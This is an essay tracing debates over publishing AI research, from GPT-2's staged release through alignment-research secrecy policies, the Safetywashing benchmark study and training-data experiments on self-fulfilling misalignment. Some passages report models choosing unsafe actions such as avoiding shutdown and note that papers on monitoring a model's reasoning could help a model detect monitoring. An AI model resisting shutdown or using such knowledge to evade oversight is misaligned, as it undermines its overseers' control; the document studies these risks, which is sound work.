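OpenAI said in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two students' attempts to replicate the model became well known, and they support rather different conclusions.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who later co-founded Conjecture, trained a model the same size as GPT-2 in about a week. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he promised to publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. After discussing it with the people who got in touch, he kept it private. OpenAI helped him test it, and it turned out to be much worse than he had thought. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the next word in a long passage, its perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next word, was 109, compared with 8.6 for GPT-2. Leahy doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest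 one OpenAI had released, but he still withheld it. He explained in his *Addendum* that someone could use it as a shortcut to a stronger model and that releasing it would undermine his message.

Leahy had at least as much hardware as OpenAI and had followed the paper as closely as he could. His failure suggests that the details OpenAI left out gave some protection, at least against a student working alone and quickly. But he believed he had found the problems and that they were easy to fix.

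Gokaslan and Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, and their colleagues published their own version of the full GPT-2 model after OpenAI's August release and before its final one. In *OpenGPT-2*, they argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on replication being difficult, and they wanted to let other people build on the model. Their copy of the training data still had close to 500,000 downloads a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

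This closely resembles the unilateralist's curse. Several groups could publish, most waited, and the one least worried about the harm decided the outcome. But it was a curse only if publication did more harm than good, and there is little sign that it did.

### Hype, scrutiny and the size of the danger

Many academics thought that OpenAI was seeking publicity. It had briefed selected journalists under an embargo. This is ordinary practice, as The Next Web pointed out, but it led to a burst of stories on the same day about an AI too dangerous to release. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher, accused the company of using danger as clickbait. Another researcher, Zachary Lipton, wrote in a post carried by Zeus News that the concern might well be genuine but that OpenAI had a history of promoting immature work through its blog. He called GPT-2 good, ordinary science that any of dozens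 of laboratories might have produced within a month or two, and asked what withholding it achieved if that was so.

A reader replied that OpenAI had already answered this by saying it expected replication and wanted some time first. Lipton was not persuaded. He agreed that machine-written text posed risks (he had trained a model to imitate individual product reviewers in 2015), but thought a publicity stunt was the wrong way to begin a serious discussion.

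Lipton was too confident about the timing. The Brown version took about six months, and several capable groups chose to wait in the meantime. His complaint about publicity is stronger, because frightening coverage leads outsiders to credit a company with power and restraint that they can't verify.

In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Hugh Zhang of Stanford argued that researchers must be able to test extraordinary claims, and that OpenAI's example of withholding GPT-2 might end a culture of sharing that had helped the whole field. He also doubted that the model was very dangerous. He argued that a technology that deceives people loses most of its power once they know it exists, whereas knowing about a nuclear bomb doesn't protect anyone from it. Society survived Photoshop, in his view, because everyone had heard of it. Zhang would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI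 had committed to a release date.

Eric Zelikman, also at Stanford, replied in *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* that text is different from pictures, because people mostly use pictures to support what they say in words and have little to fall back on if they stop trusting the words. He was especially worried about astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. Fake comments against net neutrality in the United States had been detectable because they used almost the same format, but a language model could make every comment different. Websites could respond by verifying everyone's identity, or readers could trust only people they knew. The first would take away people's anonymity and the second would leave them in echo chambers. Zelikman is persuasive about the harm of adapting in these ways, but withholding one model could only postpone it, and he himself expected a copy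 to appear online within a few months.

His better argument was that the field should practise on an easy case. Researchers would eventually have to make such decisions about more dangerous systems, and GPT-2 gave them a real example with limited consequences. This justifies the experiment even if the model was harmless, although people who see one false alarm may ignore the next warning.

Howard guessed that training the model would take 80 graphics processors for a month, or about \$50,000 in rented computing, and doubled that to allow for mistakes. Withholding GPT-2 would therefore stop people who couldn't spend \$100,000, but not a foreign government, the attacker he feared most. It might also stop many of the people who would otherwise build defences. But he also compared immediate publication to revealing a software flaw before anyone has had time to repair it, and he didn't want that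 to become normal. He ended by saying he didn't know what OpenAI should do.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, noted that both sides of this dispute borrowed ideas from computer security. OpenAI called its policy "responsible disclosure", the term for warning a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Its critics used the same field's arguments for openness: attackers will find the flaw anyway, defenders need to study it, and secrecy is poor protection. Aaron Gokaslan of the Brown group complained that OpenAI was waiting several months, when software flaws are often made public after about one month. Richard Socher of Salesforce first criticised OpenAI by arguing that such models weren't dangerous, but when his own team published one, he said that they were dangerous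 and that defenders therefore needed access.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought these arguments depended on facts about software that might not hold for AI. They set out the factors that determine whether a publication helps people cause harm more than it helps others prevent it.

How much a publication helps attackers depends first on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or from each other. It also depends on whether they can use it. They have to notice and understand the paper, and they may need money, equipment or skills that it doesn't supply. Publication therefore makes the most difference to people who can apply an idea but couldn't discover it. Who these people are depends on what the researchers release. A new insight helps skilled groups that had nearly reached it, working code helps people with less skill, and a trained model helps anyone who can't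 afford the training. Some defensive knowledge also helps attackers, as when the design of a detector shows them how to avoid it.

Defenders also gain only if they didn't already know about the problem and can use what they learn. For them, three more things matter:

- how many additional people will work on a solution after the publication;
- whether an effective solution exists, or the weakness is too basic to remove;
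- how hard it is to put the solution in place everywhere.

Nearly all of these factors favor publishing a software flaw. The maker can often write a repair within weeks, the repair removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Flaws are also relatively easy to find, so attackers may well discover them without help. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a method a security researcher published in 2003 for working out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, one building at a time.

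AI has problems of both kinds. An easy one would be a researcher finding that a particular misspelling gets abusive posts past a social network's AI filter. Spammers could find the trick by trial and error, and it takes no skill to use. But one company runs the filter and can retrain it on the new examples, which protects every user at once without their having to do anything. The researcher can warn the company, wait for the fix and then publish, so that other companies can check their own filters. The borrowed rules work well here, although spammers may find another misspelling.

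Shevlane and Dafoe's own example, in which criminals used software to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, is much harder to defend against. Few criminals could invent such software, but many more could run a published version, so publication may help attackers a great deal. They exploit the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which no software update can change. A company can require a second check before it sends money, but every other company would have to do the same, and so would families. A detector might help, but using it could mean monitoring telephone calls, paying for the computing, and interrupting honest callers by mistake. Publishing a detector may also help criminals defeat it. The Grover team found that when it used a detector to filter its model's articles, the ones that got through were harder to catch.

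They argue that most misuse of AI resembles the second case, because systems that imitate people interfere with social habits rather than code. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publication does in computer security. They reasoned from examples and did not count cases, so their conclusion is better evidence against assuming that openness is safe than for any particular estimate of the danger.

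Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to disregard the claim that "someone else will publish it anyway" and to ask what they would want the whole field to do. This is the most debatable part of their framework. OpenAI had done the opposite in May 2019, when it released the next model partly because others might replicate it. The rule prevents a field from publishing everything because each group expects the others to publish. But a group that follows the rule while its competitors ignore it alone gives up the benefits of publishing and prevents very little, so the advice makes most sense if some institution can get the others to follow it.

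The framework also covers only some of alignment researchers' concerns. It deals with deliberate misuse, and an appendix extends it to careless use, but Shevlane and Dafoe leave out structural effects such as military instability. They also don't consider techniques that bring uncontrollable AI closer. In that case there may be no attacker, and nobody knows whether an adequate defence exists.

### Attempts to make rules for the whole field

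Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, tried to explain why researchers disagreed so sharply about the same model. They suspected that most weren't arguing about values. Some feared criminals, while others feared a few rich companies controlling AI. Some thought delaying release would allow time for defences, while others thought it would achieve nothing. Those who thought much more dangerous systems would soon arrive saw a reason to develop rules early, even if GPT-2 didn't need them. Researchers can investigate at least the first two of these disagreements, for example by asking specialists in disinformation how their opponents operate.

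Whittlestone and Ovadya also pointed out that complete openness had never been normal in AI. Few laboratories always published a working system, and many left out data or code that others would need to repeat the work, often for practical or commercial reasons. A rule would have to specify what a laboratory releases, when and to whom, who decides, and who pays for the process. Biology and computer security already had institutions for this. Without similar institutions in AI, a company could cite the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping a commercial advantage. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggested assessing risks at the start of a project as well, but admitted that this is difficult when the research produces very general abilities.

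A weakness of OpenAI's process for releasing GPT-2 was that the company chose its partners and decided what to do with their findings. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" that would choose who got early access to a model. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access if they reported something unflattering.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, began working with OpenAI on publication norms in 2019. Its *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations. Researchers should disclose more about their work in papers and make it normal to discuss its consequences. Research leaders should review those consequences earlier and commend people who identify harmful ones. Conferences and journals should consider consequences in peer review and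 set up a separate process for papers that pose particular risks. The recommendations were not binding, and most of them concern how people discuss a risk. They give much less help with deciding when a risk is serious enough to stop publication.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, had already tried a compulsory rule in 2020, when it required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical aspects and possible consequences for society. Authors who saw no foreseeable consequences could say so. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos read a sample of 300 statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021). The statements covered bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, but varied widely in how specific they were and whether they discussed harms as well as benefits.

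NeurIPS replaced the requirement in 2021 with a checklist that asks authors, among many other things, whether they have discussed possible negative effects. Later versions also ask about safeguards for data or models with a high risk of misuse. Ashurst and colleagues collected all the 2020 statements for *AI Ethics Statements* (2022) and concluded that such a requirement needs clear guidance, better incentives and open discussion. A checklist is easier to complete and compare than a statement, but it gives authors less reason to think through an unfamiliar harm. Both measures also come late, because by the time authors submit to a conference, the work is complete and a preprint may already be online.

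*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, reported a survey of researchers who had published at the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS or ICML. The survey received 524 responses, about 17% of those contacted, in the autumn of 2019, shortly before OpenAI released the full GPT-2. A strong majority thought that machine-learning institutions should review research for potential harms before publication. The true level of support could be lower, because people interested in governance may have been more likely to answer. Supporting review in general is also easier than letting a reviewer block one's own paper.

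### Access without publication

Laboratories could also keep a model on their own servers and let people use it from there, an option Brundage and colleagues had described in 2018. OpenAI did this with GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, in 2020. Shevlane developed the idea in *Structured Access* (2022), proposing that developers allow controlled interaction with a system while preventing users from freely copying or modifying it. A developer can then refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and withdraw access, none of which is possible once people have downloaded the model. Structured access also earns money, which makes it much easier for companies to accept than withholding a product altogether and probably helps explain why it lasted. The restricted releases of 2026 are a stricter version of structured access.

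Offering a model only through a hosted service allows less of the scrutiny that Zhang and Lipton wanted, because the company decides what outsiders may examine. It also depends on the company keeping the model secure. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service. Someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

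OpenAI's 2019 announcement had also asked governments to monitor the spread and effects of AI more systematically. Jack Clark, who had publicly defended the GPT-2 decision as OpenAI's policy director, still supported that recommendation in 2024, but he had become warier of using imagined future risks to justify present policy. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024), Clark warned that governments rarely give up a power once they have it.

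Releasing a model can serve a company's interests, just as withholding one can. In an October 2022 email, Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to publish a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and to do so before Stability AI did. He wrote that this "helps discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and would make it harder for new competitors to raise money. The email became public in the lawsuit between Musk and Altman, and Willison (2026) reproduced it. Bostrom had mainly treated openness as a help to competitors trying to catch up, but Altman expected this release to deter them. By early 2025, in an answer Willison (2025) recorded, Altman said he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing model weights, though not all his colleagues agreed and it wasn't the company's highest priority.

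## Whether alignment research should be published, from 2022

The arguments over GPT-2 were mostly about misuse by criminals and propagandists. By 2022 many alignment researchers worried more that AI companies could use their safety papers to build stronger models. Some thought that any effective alignment research would be capabilities research almost by definition.

Whether to publish depends on how this capability externality compares with the gain in safety. Pessimists point out that far more people work on capabilities than on alignment, so a result that helps both may be used mostly by the larger group. They also think alignment requires more sequential steps than capabilities work, in which case losing a few months would hurt alignment more. Optimists reply that safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, so their accidental contribution to its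 progress is probably small.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The first big dispute was about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second one rates highly. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. OpenAI later used it in ChatGPT, which launched in November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

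In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended the work. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in its deeper problems, such as a model learning to mislead the people who judge it. He thought somebody had to get the simple version working before anyone could study how it fails. The simple version also has many of the components needed for more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other to help a human judge decide who is right.

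Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, though not the top ten, and had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. He thought others would have developed RLHF anyway once it became commercially important, and that avoiding it could backfire. If models stayed awkward to use, people would underestimate them for longer, and investment would rise more abruptly when people realized what the models could do.

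One critic replied that RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which had attracted much less attention. He said ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano answered that OpenAI had also improved the underlying model. He thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with users and made it much easier for people to try, at a time when few had noticed how good language models already were. He thought training it on examples of good conversations, without RLHF, would have had a very similar effect.

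Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it first seemed. The critic was counting total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so his $10 billion was only 2% to 5% of it. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI one to four weeks closer, while the critic's estimate was nearer eight to sixteen weeks. Both estimates are guesses about the effect of the whole product, so the part due to RLHF must be smaller.

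In February 2023 Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, became notorious for its aggressive replies. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and the critic took this as evidence that RLHF determines whether a company can sell its chatbot. But Microsoft may just have trained Sydney badly. Sydney repeated itself a great deal, unlike earlier models trained without RLHF.

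Keeping the RLHF papers secret would have done little to prevent any of this. OpenAI employed the people who developed the method, and some of them later put it into products, so secrecy could only have kept it from OpenAI's competitors. A safety team inside an AI company has to consider capability externalities when it chooses what to work on, because its employer already has the result by the time the team has a paper to publish.

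### Conjecture's procedure for keeping secrets

An independent laboratory has more control over who learns of its results, but it needs rules that its staff can follow. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) is much more specific than MIRI's 2018 announcement. It covers information that could speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, and excludes information that would only embarrass the company. Its examples of hazards range from code that trains networks faster to the fact that Conjecture is interested in a publicly known training technique, which is an attention hazard in Bostrom's terms.

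The policy sorts projects into three levels.

| Level | Who may know | What it takes to open it further |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals on a written list | Every member of the project and the coordinator must agree to make it private |
| Private | Members of listed groups, such as the staff of two laboratories | Every member must agree, and so must a strong majority of trusted outsiders, to make it public |
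| Public | Anyone | Nothing, and Conjecture assumes it can never take the information back |

At Conjecture, every secret or private project had an access document listing the people or groups who knew about it and any details they could discuss more freely. Connor Leahy, the chief executive, had access to all of these documents as "infohazard coordinator", and three colleagues were in line to succeed him in that role. Anyone could ask to start a project as a secret, and Leahy had to justify refusing. To let another person into a secret, a member first talked to the project leader and then gave everyone on the list a chance to object. The coordinator settled objections and could veto a newcomer even if everyone else agreed.

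Making a project more secret was simpler. The person proposing it had to convince the coordinator and, in most cases, the project leader. Everyone who already knew about the project went on the new list. Staff were to share secrets aloud and avoid writing them down. Conjecture would dismiss anyone who leaked deliberately, including senior managers, but would be lenient about honest mistakes.

Conjecture used a calculation to justify keeping secrets from its own employees. If each of $n$ people independently has a probability $p$ of keeping every secret, the chance that nobody leaks is $p^n$. Conjecture gave the results for 30 people, and the same formula can be used to calculate how much telling fewer people would reduce the risk of a leak.

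| Chance that each person keeps every secret | Chance that 5 people all do | Chance that 30 people all do |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 4% |

The calculation is the same as for the unilateralist's curse, except that the cause is carelessness rather than bad judgement. The percentages in the first column are illustrative, and the true ones would depend on how long people had to stay silent. But the calculation makes a good case for short lists. It also shows why Conjecture told staff to avoid the private level where possible, since nobody can count the members of a loosely defined group.

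Readers of the policy mostly worried that it would be slow. Because everyone who knows a secret must agree to release it, a secret becomes harder to release as more people learn it. Outside reviewers might take months over something that should take days. One reader suggested deadlines for the coordinator, such as two days to answer a request to add a collaborator. He also thought a second person should know all the secrets, because a chief executive who can't discuss the whole situation with anyone will find it hard to think about strategy. Another asked Conjecture to report after six months on how the policy was working, but noted that it might be hard to do this without leaking something.

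*My Mental Model of Infohazards*, a forum post, argues that a secret is stable only if nobody, one person or everybody knows it. It calls anything in between "basically just a power play" by people who want a head start, and concludes that someone who learns that others share a dangerous secret should publish it after warning the government. This overlooks the value of delay, since keeping a secret for two years may give people enough time to prepare a defence. A reader similarly argued that disclosure in stages is the best response to dangers that somebody can reduce.

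Alignment researchers also needed a rule for secrets they heard from each other. One researcher proposed that if a colleague tells you about an idea she considers dangerous, you shouldn't publish a refutation of it, even if you think the idea is obviously wrong. Somebody in the field presumably has the most accurate view of the danger, and that view may look absurd to nearly everyone else. If people repeat whatever they personally consider harmless, either the dangerous ideas leak or the people who have them stop talking to anyone.

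The proposal makes an exception for ideas you already knew or later discover yourself, which you may still discuss. For example, a stranger can't stop you from mentioning birds by declaring them a dangerous subject. Telling you something therefore never makes you more likely to spread it, so it is fairly safe to confide in you. One reader suggested that if you would have had the idea yourself a week later, you only need to keep quiet for a week.

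It is hard to know what you would have discovered on your own, and the proposal acknowledges that hearing a secret could lead you towards "rediscovering" it. People who learn of a bad idea in confidence also cannot refute it in public. The most worried person then decides what everyone else can discuss, which is a veto version of the unilateralist's curse.

### Interpretability and the H3 architecture

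Interpretability researchers study how a trained network produces its answers. In mechanistic interpretability, they trace the computation through the network's internal parts, much as an engineer might work out a program's source code from the finished software. They hope eventually to detect when a model is deceiving its users. But the same understanding could also help developers make models more capable.

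In April 2023 two researchers proposed deciding case by case whether to publish alignment research, by weighing how much a result would advance alignment against how much it would advance capabilities. They recommended first showing results with high potential to advance capabilities to a few trusted people, and publishing those with low potential widely. Posting on an alignment forum is an option in between, since its audience is smaller and more safety-minded than that of a machine-learning conference. They considered fundamental insights into how networks work the most dangerous, methods for detecting a particular property less dangerous, and further examples of a known mechanism hardly dangerous. They told beginners not to worry much about their first project.

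This test is sensible but hard to apply where it matters most. According to the same proposal, a few papers have most of the impact, so someone who has published five minor results without causing harm has learned very little about what a major one would do. The proposal also suggests that interpretability tools that are more useful for alignment tend to be more useful for capabilities too. If so, the field might have caused no harm only because its tools weren't yet good enough to be useful for either.

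Soares, who had introduced MIRI's policy of withholding results by default, took a milder position on interpretability in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. He thought the field wasn't close to any insight that would greatly improve capabilities, and that keeping its research private would hinder its growth. But he expected that if the field ever advanced enough to make a difference to safety, its researchers would find serious capability improvements first, and would need to start keeping their work private before they did. He wanted researchers at different organisations to form a network, share results freely within it, and promise not to use them to build more powerful systems. He considered it much more important for people doing direct capabilities research to stop publishing.

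Soares admitted he had no good solution to the trade-off. Researchers would have to recognise the right moment to close the field, but might do so only in retrospect. A network large enough to make rapid progress would also struggle to keep secrets. If it had 100 members, each with a 99% chance of never leaking, the chance that nobody leaked would be 37%.

Others thought secrecy would prevent interpretability from becoming useful at all. A small group might find one great insight in private, but if interpretability needs reliable tools, it will probably improve as cars did, through thousands of small changes by people who use them. One commenter said he would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if it meant everyone could look inside their models fairly easily. Another researcher thought publication was the wrong focus, because if a result would be harmful to publish,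 its author should probably have chosen a different project.

When sceptics asked for an example of interpretability speeding up capabilities, people usually cited a December 2022 paper on an architecture called H3 ("Hungry Hungry Hippos"). Most language models use attention, which compares each word with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. State space models instead carry forward a running summary of the text. Their computation grows only a little faster than the text's length, but they had been worse at language.

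Anthropic's interpretability researchers had studied "induction heads", parts of a network that find an earlier appearance of the current word and copy whatever came after it. The H3 paper drew on this work to sketch how two layers of attention can solve a simple memory task, in which a model is given a list of pairs, then the first half of one pair, and has to supply the second half. Tests like this helped the H3 team identify weaknesses in earlier state space models, which they designed H3 to fix. The paper on Hyena, a later architecture that built on H3, also credited interpretability research.

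Interpretability contributed modestly to capabilities in the case of H3. It helped to diagnose a weakness, but the efficiency on long texts came from state space models, a separate line of research. The H3 team might well have found the same weakness by ordinary testing, and the people who cited the paper as a warning didn't estimate how much time interpretability had saved. The case is a good counterexample to the claim that interpretability never helps capabilities, but it is weak evidence that the field should stop publishing.

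There were also few examples of interpretability leading to new safety methods. One critic could name only activation addition, in which researchers steer a model by adding a chosen set of numbers to its internal state. He concluded that exploratory work on how networks operate was probably harmful on balance. He argued that researchers should instead study models' values, because the results would be less useful to capabilities researchers. Defenders of exploratory work replied that it might reveal problems nobody had thought to look for.

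### The case against secrecy

One researcher entered the field convinced that dangerous ideas should stay secret, but changed his mind after seeing what happened when people kept them secret. His main complaint was that a secret idea gets no feedback. Most ideas in machine learning don't work, and it is often impossible to tell which will without testing them. Someone who thinks an idea is dangerous doesn't want to develop it, so they don't run the experiment or even search the literature properly. Several times he heard of a "super infohazardous" idea and, once he was allowed to know what it was, found that it had been public for years and had worked only sometimes.

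Researchers can rarely publish failed attempts, so an idea that seems missing from the literature may be one that several doctoral students have already tried and abandoned. People who don't know this will think dangerous insights are much easier to find than they are.

Secrecy also gives people a reason to exaggerate. Someone who claims to have a dangerous idea looks both brilliant and responsible, and nobody can check the claim. Inside an organisation, access to secrets becomes a sign of rank. Conjecture foresaw this and wrote in its policy that having access to a secret "is by no means a sign of social status", but a written rule can do little to change how colleagues regard each other.

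He thought secrecy would also slow alignment research. Science usually advances through many people building on each other's results, and the people who will solve alignment may not yet belong to any trusted circle. Einstein was a patent clerk when he published his early discoveries, and he could hardly have made them if a few professors had kept all of theoretical physics to themselves. Showing secrets to a small group of reviewers doesn't solve this, because they would soon have too many requests and would still miss most of the insights outsiders could contribute.

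His most serious charge was that secrecy can protect people who abuse their power. A leader can say that the reasons for a decision are too dangerous to share, which leaves employees no way to question it. Rules against discussing projects can stop employees from telling each other how a manager behaves, and the manager can use the same rules to threaten a whistleblower.

He would accept a claim that an idea is too dangerous to share only if it met four conditions:

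- There is strong empirical evidence that the idea substantially advances capabilities, by more than a typical paper at NeurIPS.
- Experiments have shown that it works on real machine-learning systems at scale.
- The machine-learning community doesn't already know about it.
- It has no implications for safety and would only advance capabilities.

These conditions would eliminate most bad claims, but they are too strict. To meet the first two, a safety researcher would have to develop the dangerous technique and prove that it works, which is what they were trying to avoid. By then more people would know about it and it would be easier to copy. The fourth would require researchers to publish anything with some value for safety, however much it also helped capabilities, and people disagree most about those cases. Publishing is also irreversible, while a researcher who has waited too long can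 still publish.

His critique is much more convincing against permanent secrecy than against a short delay. A researcher with a specific reason for concern could search the literature, ask two or three experts in confidence, and set a date for deciding whether to publish. This would identify many of the rediscovered ideas without anyone having to build the technique first. It wouldn't prevent leaders from abusing secrecy, so an organisation that keeps secrets also needs somebody independent who is allowed to see them.

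### Measuring the overlap between safety and capabilities

These disputes had so far relied on examples and guesses. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how closely safety and capabilities are correlated by examining the benchmarks, or standard tests, that researchers use for safety. The title is their term for presenting ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety.

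They first gave each model a single capabilities score. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics in a table $B$, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1. They then found the table's first principal component, $PC_1$, which is the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. Model $i$'s score is

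$$\text{Capabilities score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i.$$

This one number captured about 71% of the variation between the models. Finally, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the capabilities scores and the results on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means both rank the models in the same order, and −100% means the order is reversed. In every row below, a higher benchmark score means a safer model.

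| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Whether answers match human preferences | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Difficult science questions, used to study human oversight of AI | GPQA | 78% |
| Avoiding bias when a question is ambiguous | BBQ Ambiguous | −37% |
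| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
| Not simply repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the capabilities tests correlated with each other at about 68% on average. Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capabilities, so a company could improve its results on them just by training a bigger model.

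Ren and colleagues found that people can't reliably guess which safety benchmarks will correlate with capabilities. For example, the Brier score and calibration error are both standard measures of whether a model is suitably confident in its answers. The Brier score had a 96% correlation with accuracy on a test of general knowledge, because it also depends on whether the model's answers are right. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20%. Ren and colleagues recommended that anyone who introduces a safety benchmark should report its correlation with capabilities.

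*Safetywashing* shows that more capable models often do better on safety tests. That is useful evidence about benchmarks, but the worry about publication is that safety research makes models more capable, and the paper doesn't measure this capability externality. A high score on MT-Bench may come from a bigger model, from RLHF or from both, and the correlation doesn't show which. The study also leaves out interpretability, because that field had no well-established benchmarks.

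The sample was also small. With 26 independent models, a measured correlation of 40% would be compatible with a true value from about zero to about 70%, and models from the same family aren't really independent. Ren and colleagues went well beyond this evidence when they concluded that alignment theory is a "counterproductive paradigm" for choosing safety research. Their results show that several popular tests are poor measures of safety progress, but the problems behind those tests may still be important.

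A more direct method is to apply one safety technique to a model, leave everything else the same, and test both safety and capabilities before and after. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with a technique that adds stories and articles about well-behaved AI to a model's training data. Models trained on this material averaged 45% to 47% across seven capabilities tests, compared with 49% for the ordinary version. This slight reduction in capabilities is reassuring about direct effects, but it can't rule out the indirect effect that Christiano and his critic argued about, where a better-behaved product attracts more investment.

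### Alignment papers as training data

Tice and colleagues were mainly interested in a different danger. Language models are trained on text that includes science fiction about murderous computers and safety papers about how an AI might deceive its makers. A model trained on many descriptions of AI systems behaving badly might learn to behave that way itself. Alex Turner called this "self-fulfilling misalignment" in 2025. If it is a serious problem, alignment researchers could make future systems more dangerous by writing about the danger, even if every human reader uses their work responsibly.

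To test this, they trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. The four main models differed only in the AI-related text in their training data. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from ordinary text plus artificial documents, which made up about 1% of their training data. In these documents, AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. All four models then answered thousands of questions in which an AI must choose between a safe action and an unsafe but tempting one, such as avoiding shutdown. There were two sets of questions, and the artificial documents described situations like those in the first set only.

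| Training data | Unsafe choices on questions covered by the documents | Unsafe choices on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Training documents about AI clearly affected the models' choices, but the results give little reason to stop publishing alignment research. The researchers added roughly 7.4 million documents about badly behaved AI, far more than the alignment community could write. Unsafe choices rose by only six percentage points on the questions those documents covered and not at all on the others. Removing discussion of AI had a larger effect, but the filter also removed novels, news and general commentary, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from removing safety papers.

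The models then went through further training to make them helpful and safe, as commercial models do. Afterwards, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI made fewer unsafe choices than the ordinary one. It may be easier to train a model out of bad behaviour that it has learned to recognise. The documents about well-behaved AI still helped, and when the models were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on them chose the unsafe action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

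This suggests that developers can do more by adding good examples than authors can by keeping quiet. Many of the helpful documents discussed the danger openly, describing an AI that considers doing something harmful and decides against it. Adding these documents only in the last 1% of the initial training was nearly as effective, after further training, as including them throughout.

These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, which is very different from a powerful system acting over days or weeks. Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so some of the differences could be due to chance. In their tests, the good examples didn't protect a model against "emergent misalignment", an effect demonstrated in 2025 in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general.

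The team's documents about badly behaved AI could be used to make a model worse. The team still released them, along with the models and the good examples, because it judged that the harmful effect was modest and that anyone who wanted a misaligned model had simpler ways to make one.

The case for withholding technical details from models is stronger. A paper that explains how developers monitor a model's written reasoning could help a later model detect when it is being monitored. Adding stories about well-behaved AI to the training data won't remove that knowledge. Filtering out such papers might help, since experiments in 2025 found that removing a technical subject from the training data can leave a model deeply ignorant of it.

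An author who wants people but not models to read a text can mark it with a canary string, a long, unique sequence of characters that developers can search for when they prepare training data. Benchmark designers use canary strings to keep their questions out of training sets. If a model can later reproduce the string, its training data probably included some marked text. Adding a string takes almost no effort and doesn't restrict human readers, but the method depends on developers choosing to filter. It also fails when somebody quotes or summarises the text without copying the string.

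Developers can filter by subject without help from authors, but they will lose much more text. Tice and colleagues' filter flagged 9.3% of the main training data. It would make more sense for authors to mark the details of particular tests and monitoring systems and leave general discussion of AI risk unmarked. Even then, a model that has never read about those systems will be less able to help researchers improve them.

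## From quiet advice to public calls for a pause, 2015 to 2023

Alignment researchers worried for years about accidentally speeding up AI, but few tried to slow it down before 2022. They mostly dealt with people outside their field at private meetings or as advisers.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people concerned about long-term risks. An accompanying open letter called for more research on making AI reliable and beneficial, and Elon Musk gave $10 million to fund some of it. Two years later the institute organised another conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss limits on genetic engineering. Participants endorsed the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, which included cooperation between developers to avoid cutting corners on safety, and a healthy exchange between researchers and policymakers.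 The principles were voluntary and didn't call for slower progress, so the heads of AI companies could sign them without changing their plans.

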